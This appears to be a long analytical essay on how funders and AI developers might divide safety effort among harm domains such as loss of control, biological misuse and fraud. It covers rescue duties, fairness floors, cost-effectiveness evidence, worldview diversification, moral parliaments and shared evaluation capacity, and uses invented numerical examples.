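The main objection is that other people die when the money that could have saved them is spent on a rescue. Building fences around wells might save two children for the price of rescuing one. BMJ's *Rescuing the Duty to Rescue* (2014) describes the rule as a psychological tendency to spend heavily on identifiable victims at the expense of anonymous ones, and calls it indefensible. Graham similarly argues that safety regulations save lives as real as those saved in emergency rooms, although we may never learn whose.

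Giving rescues a fixed extra weight is a weak answer to this objection. Such a weight might allow one rescue if five other people die as a result but forbid it if six do, and few people who feel strongly about rescue would accept that as a description of what they value. A narrower duty is easier to defend: anyone who can prevent a serious harm with little sacrifice of their own should do so. This duty avoids most of the objection because it requires so little, but it doesn't cover rescues that require a large sacrifice.

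In AI, the duty to rescue falls on whoever knows of the victim and can help. A bank employee might see a customer about to send their savings to a scammer using a cloned voice, or a developer's abuse team might read a report of an attack in progress. The duty can justify paying for enough staff to respond to such cases, which is probably a small part of all safety effort. But it gives a foundation planning next year's grants little reason to favour one domain over another.

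Appeals to identifiable victims don't justify work on present harms in general, though people sometimes use them that way. Nobody can name the people whom fraudsters will rob next year, or the victims of a future pandemic. The difference is that fraud will certainly have victims. Suppose five people each have a one-in-five chance of losing their savings. In one case exactly one of them will lose everything, and in the other either all five will or none will. The expected loss is the same, and we can't identify a victim in advance in either case. Anyone who would rather prevent the first case needs an argument about the certainty of harm, which the rule of rescue doesn't provide.

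### Groups whom a total would neglect

A division of effort can avert the most harm in total and still do nothing for a particular group. Suppose a hiring tool treats speakers of a minority language unfairly. If there are few of them and the problem is expensive to fix, a welfare-maximising budget may never pay for the fix. One argument that they still have a claim to some minimum of protection is that public safety effort is supposed to serve everyone.

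A total may also leave out harm to some people because of how researchers measured it. Heinzerling points out that most of the disease studies used for American risk estimates covered only white male workers, although women, children, the elderly and poor people may be more vulnerable. Better data would fix this, and someone who only wants to avert the most harm should also want better data. A separate duty of fairness matters when the data are good and a group still gets nothing.

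*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a minimum might work. The study estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models, then calculated how each person would fare under different ways of combining those preferences into one model. When the model maximised total welfare, some people did worse than if it had chosen between answers at random. Setting a minimum for everyone removed the worst outcomes but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it more. Most of this loss was due to a few people whose minimum was hard to meet. The experiment concerned a model's answers, so it doesn't show how much welfare would be lost by dividing a safety budget fairly.

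This duty applies most clearly to governments, since they act on behalf of everyone, and perhaps also to developers whose models serve the general public. Private donors can usually choose a cause without wronging the people they leave out. The duty justifies as much effort as it takes to bring the neglected group up to the minimum, which may be none if the group is already there.

The difficulty is that harm domains don't correspond to groups of people. Money reserved for "discrimination" may fund work that never reaches the minority it is meant to help, and that minority may suffer most in a pandemic. A defender of the duty should concede this and apply the minimum to people instead of domains. Wojtowicz and colleagues' method allows this, because it can set a minimum for a person or a whole group. A funder would then check how well each group is protected against all AI harms together,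 and reserve effort for a single domain only where that is the best way to help.

### Different rules for different bodies

In health care, planners working within a budget seem to need cost-effectiveness, while doctors seem to need something closer to the rule of rescue. Some philosophers argue that a health service can follow both through an "institutional division of moral labour". A committee decides in advance how many ambulances to buy and which drugs to stock, mostly by comparing costs with benefits. Doctors and nurses then use those resources to do what they can for the patient in front of them.

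This works partly because the committee deals with people it cannot identify. It can decide that a drug is too expensive without refusing it to anyone by name. A doctor who made the same calculation at the bedside would lose the patient's trust, so the committee has its own reasons to include the doctors' rule in its plan.

The separation is incomplete. Committees have sometimes accepted higher costs for treatments at the end of life, and emergency doctors stop trying to revive a patient when success becomes very unlikely. Doctors choose treatments mainly on grounds other than cost, but they notice when one is very expensive.

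For AI, this suggests that the two board members from the first section may each be right about a different organisation. A legislature or large foundation can compare domains and decide how much capacity each should get. A bank's fraud team should then protect the bank's customers without asking whether its salaries would do more good in biosecurity, and a developer's abuse team should respond to the victim who has written to it.

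The weak point of this analogy is that AI safety has no equivalent of the committee, which sets a national health service's overall budget and can move money between departments. If every organisation looks after its own domain and none compares the domains, a harm that falls under nobody's role may get no effort at all. An independent donor has few duties of its own under any of the four grounds, so it is well placed to look for such gaps.

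### What a floor costs

We can add any of these duties to the 49-team example as a floor, meaning a minimum number of teams for one domain. Suppose a duty requires at least 16 teams in C. The best plan without a floor put only four there, so C now gets exactly 16. The planner still divides the other 33 to avert the most harm, at four teams in A for each one in B. This gives A 26.4 teams and B 6.6, where the fractions represent part-time teams. The new plan averts 46.5 units of harm instead of 49, because work in C averts 4 more units than before but work in A and B averts about 6.5 fewer.

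| Minimum teams in C | Teams in A, B and C | Harm averted | Weight on harm in C that gives the same split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 36, 9, 4 | 49.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 32.8, 8.2, 8 | 48.6 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 26.4, 6.6, 16 | 46.5 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 20, 5, 24 | 43.3 | 3.3 |

The last column shows that a floor works like an extra weight on the protected domain. With 16 teams in C, one more team there would avert 0.25 units, compared with 0.58 in A. A planner with no floor who counted each unit of harm in C as 2.3 units would choose the same split. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally, for their model, that setting minimums for people has the same effect as maximising a weighted total that gives extra weight only to those who would otherwise fall below their minimum.

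A floor and a weight lead to different decisions when circumstances change. If teams in C turned out to be half as effective as the planner thought, a planner using the weight of 2.3 would cut C to about five teams, while one using the floor would keep all 16. If the total grew to 196 teams, the best plan would put 16 in C anyway, so the floor would not change it. A funder therefore has to know whether it owes people a certain amount of effort or only extra consideration.

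The loss of 2.5 units doesn't refute the duty, because someone who believes in the duty never claimed that it averts the most harm. But the loss still matters, since it falls on the people in A and B. A board that learns of it may decide that it owes C eight teams rather than 16, which reduces the loss to 0.4 units. The loss also grows faster as the floor rises, and going from 16 teams to 24 adds another 3.2 units.

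Floors can fail badly when domains need setup work before they avert any harm. Suppose setup uses up ten teams in each domain. Without a floor, the best plan puts every team in A and averts 37.5 units. With a floor of 16 teams in C, the best plan averts 33.7. With a floor of nine, the best plan puts about 13 teams in C and averts 34.1. But a planner who assigns exactly nine teams to C averts only 32.9, because those teams never finish the setup. That planner has met the duty without helping anyone in C, so it is better to define a duty by the protection people receive than by the number of teams.

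A floor limits how much can be lost by ignoring cost-effectiveness. Some critics would say that the 5% loss in the invented example greatly understates the danger. But even if the 16 teams in C averted no harm, the other 33 would avert 38.5 units, compared with 47 if all 49 worked in A and B. That 18% loss is serious, but far smaller than the gap found in global health. *The moral imperative toward cost-effectiveness in global health* (Ord, 2013) reports that the least effective HIV/AIDS programme produces less than 0.1% of the value of the most effective one. Ord's comparison is also between programmes for the same disease. A duty to people with HIV gives no reason to choose the worst programme, and a funder with a duty to fraud victims should likewise look for whatever protects them best.

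### American evidence on separate budgets

Researchers have tried to measure how much a country loses by not putting life-saving money to its best use. Graham and Vaupel's *Value of a Life* (1981) compared 57 American life-saving programmes and found striking differences between agencies in the cost of saving a life. Arrow, Cropper and colleagues argue that moving money among environmental, health and safety regulations could save significant numbers of lives at lower cost.

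The best-known estimate is in Tengs and Graham's *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996). It builds on *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995), which collected published estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures, ranging from vaccination and airplane safety to asbestos controls. Tengs and Graham kept the 185 measures that had national figures for costs and effects. They asked experts how far the country had implemented each one, and used the answers to estimate how much it was spending and how many years of life it was saving. Then they calculated what the same money would achieve if it went to the most cost-effective measures first.

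Tengs gives the results in a report for the think tank NCPA. The 185 measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000 years. Heinzerling reports that this reallocation would have averted 60,200 more deaths each year. Alternatively, the country could have saved as many lives as before for $31.1 billion less. This saving is larger than the original budget because some of the measures save more money than they cost.

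One comparison in Tengs's report shows where such gains come from. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease and treating those who had it cost $236 per year of life saved, yet a fifth of black newborns were not screened. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to screening would have saved 192 more years of life, with a negligible effect on the plant workers.

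Heinzerling's most damaging criticism is that the study counted some spending that never happened. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and the EPA had implemented only 11 of those. Yet Tengs said that the study treated only 20 of all 185 measures as completely unimplemented. So the study must have assumed at least some spending on 59 or more environmental measures that no agency had required. Tengs replied that, according to the experts, companies might have adopted some of these measures without regulation. Heinzerling finds this implausible for such expensive controls, and the claim does seem to need better evidence than the study offered.

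The cost data had other problems. Some measures appeared several times with different estimates, and the controls at phosphorus plants appeared five times. In the 1995 study, one estimate for controlling arsenic at glass plants was $2.3 million per year of life saved and another was $51 million. Heinzerling also argues that estimates made before a regulation takes effect tend to overstate its cost, because companies later find cheaper ways to comply. The study also reduced future benefits by 5% a year, which particularly affects measures against cancer, since cancer often develops decades after exposure. Tengs defended this by arguing that we would otherwise always have a reason to invest the money and save more lives later. Heinzerling answers that we cannot postpone controlling pollution and still prevent the same deaths.

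These criticisms make the figure of 60,200 unreliable, but they probably do not remove the whole gain. According to the NCPA, the study covered 139 government regulations, which accounted for only $4.11 billion of the $21.4 billion. Excluding that sum would still leave most of the money.

Separate budgets account for only part of this gain, because a country can also spend badly within a domain. Over half of the life-saving potential that the study found was in medicine, where some of the best opportunities were as simple as doctors advising patients to stop smoking. Reallocating money among the 139 regulations would have saved 117,000 more years of life, less than a fifth of the total gain, and part of that would have come from better choices within a single agency. Also, much of the $21.4 billion was never in a public budget. If a government stops requiring a paper mill to install a filter,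 the mill keeps the money instead of giving it to a clinic.

Some of this carries over to AI. When organisations with separate budgets never compare results, large differences in what they achieve can persist for years. A funder can often gain a lot by choosing better projects within a domain, without giving up any duty. It should also check that someone is doing the fraud work before proposing to move effort from fraud to biology, because a programme that has only been announced has no staff to move.

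The numbers themselves do not apply to AI safety. Tengs and Graham could use published estimates of cost per year of life saved for hundreds of measures, but no comparable estimates exist for work on loss of control. Their method also counted only lives, so a programme against discriminatory hiring would score almost nothing however well it worked. It would also undervalue catastrophes in the distant future, since at a discount rate of 5%, a billion deaths in 500 years count for less than one death today.

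## Theory: splitting the budget among worldviews

A board may put 23 teams in A, 6 in B and 20 in C because its members are unsure which outlook to plan by, rather than because they give harm in C a high weight or feel a duty to the people there. Suppose A is loss of control, B is biological misuse and C is fraud, and the members lean 60 to 40 towards putting catastrophes first rather than measurable harm to people today. They could divide the 49 teams in the same ratio, about 29 to 20, and let each outlook guide its own share. The 29 teams would then split four to one between loss of control and biological misuse, as before, and the other 20 would work on fraud.

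The 40% share looks like a floor of 20 teams for C, but if the total grew to 196 teams, the share would rise to about 78 while the floor stayed at 20. The share would also change if the members changed their minds about the two outlooks, but a duty would not. Splitting a budget this way, instead of spending it all according to the best guess, is called worldview diversification. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, developed it for charity in general, and this example extends it to AI harms.

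### The 2016 argument

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These include beliefs about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty, which are hard to separate. For example, one person may prefer funding malaria nets over work on the far future because future people matter less to them, and another because they distrust long-range forecasts.

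The statement begins with the case against diversifying. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell, a malaria charity could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against caging hens could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. Someone who values a hen-year as much as a human year should think the campaigns 10,000 times as good as the malaria charity. Someone who values humans 100 times as much should still think the campaigns 100 times as good, and someone who gives hens no moral weight should think them worthless. It would be a strange coincidence if the right moral weights made the campaigns and the charity about equally good. So one worldview probably leads to far better giving than the others, and a funder who wants to do the most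 expected good should back its best guess. A foundation has no reason to fear a bet that does no good in the way an investor fears bankruptcy.

Karnofsky defends diversification when a funder finds several worldviews highly plausible and returns diminish quickly within each. For causes such as farm animal welfare or risks from advanced AI, he guesses that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has $10 million and ten worldviews, one of which offers opportunities five times as good as the rest. If $1 million does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the others, an equal split does 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting all $10 million into the best one does 5 × 2 = 10.

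If the same pattern of returns holds at every scale, the funder does more good by favouring one worldview than by splitting the budget equally. The best plan puts about 53% in the favourite and 5% in each of the others, which gives 15.7 units. The case for spreading weakens as the favourite's advantage grows. If the favourite is 100 times as good, the best plan leaves about 1% for the other nine together. Karnofsky accepts that the argument works only when worldviews have reasonably similar expected value, and his own hen example doesn't seem to meet that condition for anyone who gives hens moderate weight.

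Karnofsky thinks allowing for mistakes makes the expected values more similar. Suppose that one unknown worldview of the ten is really worth 1,000 units per $1 million and another is worth nothing. The favourite's expected value is then 104 units and each of the others' is about 101. Splitting the budget equally does about 1,011 units of good in expectation, and concentrating it on the favourite does 208. The gain from splitting still depends on diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times as much good, concentrating would do slightly better, with 1,040 units.

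People who think worldviews share no common measure have another argument for splitting the budget. Suppose ten people with different fundamental values agree on a rule before they know which of them will get the $10 million. If the winner spends it all on one cause, each person has a one-in-ten chance of 2 units of what they value, or 0.2 on average. If the winner must split the money equally, each person gets 1 unit for certain. They would all choose the equal split, even though the winner would then get only half as much of what they value. But real funders never made such an agreement, so it is less clear why they should follow it.

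Diversifying also has practical benefits. A funder that already has staff in several causes can expand quickly if its views change, and it can learn from causes where results come sooner. Karnofsky named AI risk as a cause where a funder would probably have no impact, so a foundation that backed only such causes might never find out whether its judgement was good. But he advises individual donors against diversifying, even if they give $100,000 a year, and says the same to anyone highly confident that one cause is best.

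### How the choice of unit can reverse a ranking

*Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) contrasts two ways to divide money. Under the "default approach", a funder picks one metric, such as lives improved per dollar, and makes a grant if it would do more good than the last dollar the funder expects to spend. Under the alternative, the funder divides the money into buckets, each with its own standard. One bucket might pay for whatever most improves humanity's long-term prospects, another for whatever most helps people in the near term, and another for near-term work that counts animals too. Each grant is then compared only with the last dollar the funder expects to spend from the same bucket.

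A single metric causes trouble when the funder is unsure about morality, because the result depends on the unit. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and that it doesn't matter at all. Karnofsky's "comparison method A" counts value in human lives, so a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average. "Comparison method B" counts value in chicken lives, so a human is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other. If that number is a billion, a human is worth about 500 million chickens on average.

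| Grant | Value in human lives (method A) | Value in chicken lives (method B) |
|---|---|---|
| Help 300,000 chickens | 1,500 | 300,000 |
| Help 1,000 humans | 1,000 | about 500 billion |

The probabilities are the same in both columns, but the better grant is different. To average across moral views, we have to hold the value of something constant across them, and the views don't determine whether that should be the human or the chicken. Karnofsky finds method A more intuitive, because someone who cares about animals thinks more is at stake in the world as a whole, but he sees no clear principle for choosing it.

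The problem arises even without astronomical numbers. Suppose our board thinks there is an equal chance that a unit of harm in C is ten times as bad as one in A or B, or a tenth as bad. If the board measures in units of A, harm in C is 5.05 times as bad on average, and the best split of 49 teams is 12 in A, 3 in B and 34 in C. If it measures in units of C, harm in A and B is 5.05 times as bad on average, and the best split gives C almost nothing.

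Karnofsky also objects that the default approach assumes without argument that speculative estimates can be trusted, which some people dispute. A funder who doubts that anyone can estimate effects on the far future has no reason to accept a calculation dominated by such an estimate.

The last objection is a hypothetical case about what Karnofsky calls "outlier opportunities". A funder has $100 million. Campaigns for hens improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, which the funder counts as 5 human-years. The best human charities improve one human-year for $500, so the campaigns are 2,500 times as good and get all the money. Then somebody finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human-years for $1 million, or 2 human-years per dollar. That is 1,000 times as good as the usual human charity but less than half as good as the campaigns, so a funder following the default approach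 would reject it. Karnofsky thinks there is a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment, because it does a huge and unusual amount of good on one worldview while giving up a modest, ordinary amount on the other, in this case 1% of what the campaigns would have achieved.

By the same reasoning, a board devoted to preventing catastrophes might pay for a cheap filter that would stop most voice-cloning scams. It is hard to decide what counts as an outlier. Karnofsky suggests that the first dollars spent on any cause might qualify, since they pay for staff who can find the best grants, but he calls this highly debatable.

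### How large each bucket should be

The simplest rule would be an equal split, which Karnofsky calls "blunt and unprincipled". A better rule would consider how much credence the funder has in each worldview and how much is at stake if it is right. These two considerations can lead to very different splits. Suppose worldview A has 80% credence and worldview B has 20%, but B's opportunities would be 1,000 times as good as A's. Dividing by credence gives B a fifth of the money. Multiplying credence by stakes favours B by 250 to one, which would give it nearly everything. Karnofsky expected to settle somewhere between the two. But comparing A's and B's opportunities requires a common scale, and the lack of one was a reason for having buckets. A note in the update acknowledges this problem and says it is unclear how far worldviews lack a common scale.

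Bucket sizes could also depend on agreements that supporters of different worldviews would make. For example, the long-term bucket might get more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century rises above some level, and less if the risk falls below another. Both sides could expect to gain, because each would have more money when that money could do more good. Karnofsky would even honour deals that people would have made before they knew the facts. Such a deal would justify a larger long-term bucket if risks from AI prove larger than anyone expected.

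Open Philanthropy expected to reserve about 10% of its capital for "straightforward charity", much like a guaranteed minimum, and at least half for long-term buckets. It would set the sizes by judgement rather than by a formula. Staff would write down their own preferred splits and discuss their differences, and the donors would make the final decision.

### Coefficient Giving's current version

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews:

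- Global Health and Wellbeing, which generally favours measurable gains and often helps some of the world's poorest people;
- Global Catastrophic Risk, which aims to prevent unlikely events that could do extraordinary or permanent damage;
- Scientific and Technological Progress, which looks for improvements in discovery and innovation that build on each other;
- Animal-Inclusive, which extends moral concern to other animals.

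In 2016, Karnofsky tended to think that the plausible worldviews had roughly similar expected value. Coefficient Giving now finds an argument from moral philosophy most compelling. On this argument, worldviews may be incommensurable, meaning that they share no scale. A person who values social bonds among people alive today and a person who adds up welfare over millions of years disagree about what kind of thing matters, as well as how much. Coefficient Giving therefore generally divides money by how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that the result will not do the most good by any single standard. It admits that this philosophical position is controversial.

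Coefficient Giving argues that diminishing returns can justify spreading the money across worldviews even if a shared scale exists. It also considers the objection that a funder with perfect information might find that one worldview leads to far better opportunities than the rest, and should then put everything there, just as an investor who knew which stock would do best would buy only that stock. It replies that the investor is uncertain about facts, whereas people with the same evidence can reasonably disagree about values.

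If a shared scale exists and one worldview is hundreds of times better on it, diminishing returns justify only a little spreading. Coefficient Giving doubts this is its situation because worldviews are so hard to compare, but someone who has already assumed a shared scale cannot give that reply. Even without a shared scale, a separate principle of fairness is needed to justify giving 20% of the money to a worldview with 20% credence. Coefficient Giving doesn't claim to have a precise formula and says it might choose differently if one worldview came to seem overwhelmingly better.

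### Inconsistent trade-offs

Separate buckets can also produce a worse result by every bucket's own standard. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) shows this for a funder who gives each cause a fixed sum every year. In an AI version of the argument, suppose fraud and biology each have ten teams. This year, an eleventh fraud team would avert 4 units of fraud, while the least useful biology team averts 2 units of biological harm. Next year the figures are reversed. If the funder has eleven fraud teams and nine biology teams this year, then nine fraud teams and eleven biology teams next year, it averts 2 more units of each harm over the two years than if it keeps ten teams on each.

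This is an improvement however one weighs fraud against biological harm. If the buckets stay fixed, the funder also acts on contradictory values, as if a unit of biological harm were at least twice as bad as a unit of fraud this year and at most half as bad next year.

An obvious remedy is to let buckets trade, which the 2018 update already allowed. It also let a bucket save money for a better year, which would capture some of the gain from trading without negotiation. Evaluators' time can't be saved up, so trades matter more when people are the scarce resource. Sempere regards trading as a hack, because the exchange rate between causes would depend on how well each side bargains. He would prefer funders to estimate the relative value of work in different causes and equalise marginal returns, but concedes that this isn't yet possible. Such estimates are fairly advanced in global health but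 very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future.

The objection works against rigid budgets, which Sempere acknowledges are probably simpler than what Open Philanthropy did. But it doesn't prove that a funder has one true exchange rate to discover. Some people have several values and no settled way to weigh them, but can still look for trades that serve them all.

Changing the weights freely from case to case could create a similar problem. *Accounting for Context* (2026), which studies moral uncertainty in general, identifies a class of methods that adjust the credence in each moral theory to the context but can fail to prefer an action that every theory ranks above the alternative.

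### Badly drawn worldviews

Diversifying among worldviews is only as good as the list of worldviews. Chappell (2024), in *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, supports the practice but argues that Open Philanthropy's list does not justify its grants. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher, focuses on the near-term bucket that counts only humans. It seems to depend on whether we should ignore animals and future people, and Chappell does not find either question especially uncertain. He suggests replacing the three buckets with these:

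- pure suffering reduction, which would include animal welfare;
- reliable global capacity growth, which would include most global health work, because healthy people go on to help others;
- high-impact long shots, which would include work on existential risk.

The choice among worldviews depends mainly on how much we trust explicit expected-value estimates and on how much good comes indirectly from improving human lives.

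Commenters on the post doubted that this would preserve current global health work. A funder who wanted to increase human capacity might favour people with the best economic prospects, or pay for larger families, over saving infants in very poor countries. Chappell replied that saving lives in poor countries is so cheap that it is probably still a good way to build capacity. Another commenter objected that many donors value saving lives for its own sake, and that inventing another rationale for them would be dishonest. Chappell answered that he was trying to change what funders believe.

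Coefficient Giving's current list partly addresses this objection because it distinguishes worldviews by evidence and theories of change as well as by who counts morally. But as with the list of AI risks, splitting one category into two can change the budget without any new evidence about harm.

### Moral parliaments

A moral parliament is a model in which delegates represent worldviews in proportion to the funder's credence in them. The funder must still choose how the delegates decide. In this invented example, a parliament divides ten evaluators among three AI projects. The numbers are each project's value under each worldview.

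| Worldview and share of delegates | Fraud checks | Biology tests | Control research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present victims first (40%) | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Long-term future first (35%) | 1 | 60 | 100 |
| Proven ways to save lives first (25%) | 5 | 8 | 0 |

"My Favorite Theory" follows the worldview with the most credence, so all ten evaluators work on fraud. "Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness" multiplies each score by its worldview's share and adds up the results for each project. The totals are 5.6 for fraud, 25.4 for biology and 35.4 for control research, so all ten work on control. If delegates approve every project that scores at least half as high as their favourite, biology is the only project they all approve. In a "moral marketplace", each worldview controls its own share of the budget, which puts 4 evaluators on fraud, 2.5 on biology and 3.5 on control.

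Dividing every score in the long-term row by 100 leaves that worldview's ranking unchanged, but fraud now has the highest weighted total. The other three methods give the same answers as before. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises the weighted total because theories with low credence and very high stakes can dominate it. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes that when nobody knows how theories compare, each should have influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its scores. Buckets sized by credence follow the same principle.

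Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a Moral Parliament Tool that lets users try these methods on 19 hypothetical projects. The tool scores each project based on what it achieves, how likely it is to succeed or backfire, and what matters under each worldview. In one test, the team modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their resources. A 2019 survey had found that about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, so the team made two-thirds of the delegates utilitarians of various kinds. The delegates considered three projects in global health and development, three in animal welfare and three in catastrophic risk, including one on AI and one on pandemics.

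My Favorite Theory strongly favoured catastrophic risk. Under the weighted total, money went to AI and shrimp welfare, while under ranked-choice voting it went to shrimp welfare. Approval voting spread money across the cause areas, though standard global health projects got surprisingly little. The marketplace and a related bargaining method spread it most widely. The delegates had the same values throughout, so these differences came from the choice of method.

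The results also depended on factual assumptions. In another test that gave every worldview the same number of delegates, a campaign to raise awareness of existential threats did poorly at first. When the team made its assumed scale ten times as large, the weighted total and the bargaining method both favoured it, but approval voting still did not. The team also found it hard to agree on the scores, and warned that some moral theories may not fit the model. Someone who thinks mainly about what is permissible may not have a numerical score for each project.

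A board can use a parliament to see which of its disagreements affect the budget. But the board still has to choose a method, and that choice may need as much defence as the original split.

### Dividing the bucket that contains AI

Worldview diversification divides money among broad approaches to doing good, and several AI harms can fall under the same approach. Loss of control and biological misuse, for example, both fit in the Global Catastrophic Risk bucket. The funder still needs a rule for choosing between them, and here the 2018 update returns to a single standard, that a grant should do more good than the last dollar spent from the bucket. To apply it, the funder has to guess how the returns to each kind of work change as spending grows.

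A different list of worldviews might separate biological misuse from loss of control. Chappell suggests that long shots might need a further split by how speculative they are, with pandemic preparedness as an intermediate case that is more robust than AI risk work but has lower expected value. The two harms could then draw on different buckets, although the dangers would not have changed.

Fraud, by contrast, would probably belong under Global Health and Wellbeing, where a project to protect bank customers from cloned voices would compete with cheap ways to save lives in poor countries, and might well lose every time. A foundation could therefore fund all four worldviews generously and still spend nothing on fraud or discrimination.

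A funder could instead define worldviews within AI safety, as the board did with its 29 and 20 teams. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* does something similar for building the effective altruism movement. Its delegates represent different views on how to build the movement, including how far to focus on AI, and choose among projects such as AI safety fellowships and campus groups. Rethink Priorities does not endorse the model's conclusions, because it lacks reliable data on what each project achieves. A parliament for AI harms would need the same kind of data about evaluators, and its designers would first have to decide which worldviews deserve delegates.

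## Theory and models: what shared capacity does to each division

A foundation can divide its money exactly as planned and still get a very different division of work if a fraud team needs the same computer chips, security staff and week of access to an unreleased model as a biology team. The three approaches so far overlook this because they each set a number of teams for each domain and assume that a team can start work as soon as it has funding.

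### What one team's use leaves for another

Some shared capacity is rival, meaning that one team's use leaves less for the others. An evaluator who spends Tuesday testing what a model knows about pathogens can't spend that day testing how well it imitates voices. Other capacity is reusable, such as software that records what a model does during a test. One team can use it without leaving less for another.

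Most evaluations need both work that other teams can reuse and resources that each run uses up. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) distinguishes the resources needed to develop an evaluation, for example to work out a method or build a dataset, from those needed to run it, which include computing power, time and people. A fraud team may be able to reuse part of what a biology team has developed, but every run takes more computing power and staff time.

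Separate budgets can leave reusable tools unbuilt. Suppose seven teams in the 49-team example could build and maintain a monitoring tool that makes work in every domain 10% more effective. With the tool, the other 42 teams would avert 49.9 units of harm, compared with 49 units from all 49 teams without it. Yet no domain would build it alone. If A gave up seven of its 36 teams, the harm it averts would fall from 36 units to 35.5. B would lose almost half of its benefit, and C has only four teams, too few to build the tool. If each domain instead gives up a seventh of its teams, each averts 1.8% more harm than before. Under a floor measured in teams, C's contribution would count as a breach of the duty, even though the people in C would be better protected.

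Sharing capacity also changes which tests are worth running. *The science and practice of proportionality* calls an evaluation necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is at least as effective for the risk in question. That comparison covers one risk at a time. When domains compete for the same testers, a test that is second best for both fraud and biology may be better than two specialised tests, because the testers only have to run one. The article says a test can be much more informative about one harm than about another, and in that case the gain from sharing it is smaller.

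### When the largest domain needs the scarce capacity

Now suppose that teams need evaluation slots as well as money. A slot is a fixed period of access to a new model, with the computing power to test it. There are 74 slots, and nobody can buy more this year. Each A team needs two slots, and each B or C team needs one.

Without this limit, the best split would be 36 teams in A, 9 in B and 4 in C, which would need 85 slots. Each team that moves out of A frees one slot, so 11 teams have to move, which leaves 25 in A. The other 24 are still divided nine to four, with 16.6 in B and 7.4 in C. This split averts 47.7 units of harm in total.

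If the planner also has a duty to keep at least 16 teams in C, the best split is 25, 8 and 16, which averts 46.5 units. The duty now reduces the harm averted by 1.2 units, compared with 2.5 when slots were unlimited. The reduction is smaller because the shortage of slots had already pushed teams out of A, where they would have averted the most harm, and not because work in C has become more effective.

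### When the protected domain needs it

The result is very different if each C team needs two slots, each A or B team needs one, and there are 53 slots. The split of 36 teams in A, 9 in B and 4 in C uses exactly 53, so the limit does not affect a planner without a floor. With the floor, C's 16 teams take 32 slots, which leaves 21 for about 17 teams in A and 4 in B. The remaining 12 teams stand idle, and the harm averted falls from 49 units to 38.7.

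| Minimum teams in C | Harm averted, unlimited slots | Harm averted, 74 slots, A teams need two | Harm averted, 53 slots, C teams need two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| 8 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| 16 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 38.7 |
| 24 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 24.8 |

A floor of eight teams reduces the total benefit by almost nothing with 74 slots and by 2.5 units with 53. A floor of 24 reduces it by about half in the last column, because 20 teams have no slots. Before a board accepts a duty of a given size, it should ask what the protected work uses besides money. For example, tests of whether scam messages fool people might need many volunteers and little computing power, while tests of whether a model can escape its controls might need the reverse.

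Splitting the teams among worldviews can fail in the same way. The board that gave 20 teams to fraud because 40% of its credence favoured present harms would avert 45.1 units with unlimited slots. With 53 slots, those 20 teams use 40, 16 of the other 29 teams stand idle, and the total falls to 33.1 units. If the board divides the slots 60 to 40 instead of the teams, it averts 44.3 units, though fraud gets fewer than 11 teams. A board that wants each worldview to have influence in proportion to the board's credence in it should divide the scarcest resource, which may not be money.

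### What one more slot is worth

Without a limit on slots, adding a fiftieth team would avert about half a unit of harm. With 74 slots and no floor, adding one would avert only about 0.1 units, because the new team needs a slot and the planner can free one only by moving another team out of A. A 75th slot would avert about 0.2 units by letting a team move into A.

In the case with 53 slots and a floor of 16, 12 teams are already idle, so a funder who responded to slow progress by hiring more teams would not raise the total. One more slot would add about 0.7 units. Twelve more would put every team to work and raise the total from 38.7 units to 46.5.

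A shadow price depends on the plan as well as the resource. Without the floor, a 54th slot would avert no more harm, since the best split already fits within 53. The floor also has a shadow price. Lowering it from 16 teams to 15 averts about 1.2 more units of harm with 53 slots, compared with 0.3 when slots are unlimited. A board can use the floor's shadow price to decide whether to lower the floor or look for more slots first.

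Real planners don't know what extra access is worth. They can ask each team what it would do with another week, although every team has a reason to exaggerate. Idle staff and long queues are less precise signs, but they are harder to fake.

### Taking computing power from customers or from research

So far the number of slots has been fixed, but an AI developer can choose how much computing power to give safety research. Gan models whether capability research or customers should give up computing power when safety research gets more. At the start, capability research has 50% of the developer's computing power, safety research 5% and customers 45%. The model covers 18 months in which AI advances from automating coding to surpassing top human experts, while the developer's computing power doubles every six months.

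In any month, the risk of permanently losing control is

(risk of operating at the current capability level + risk per step forward × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge).

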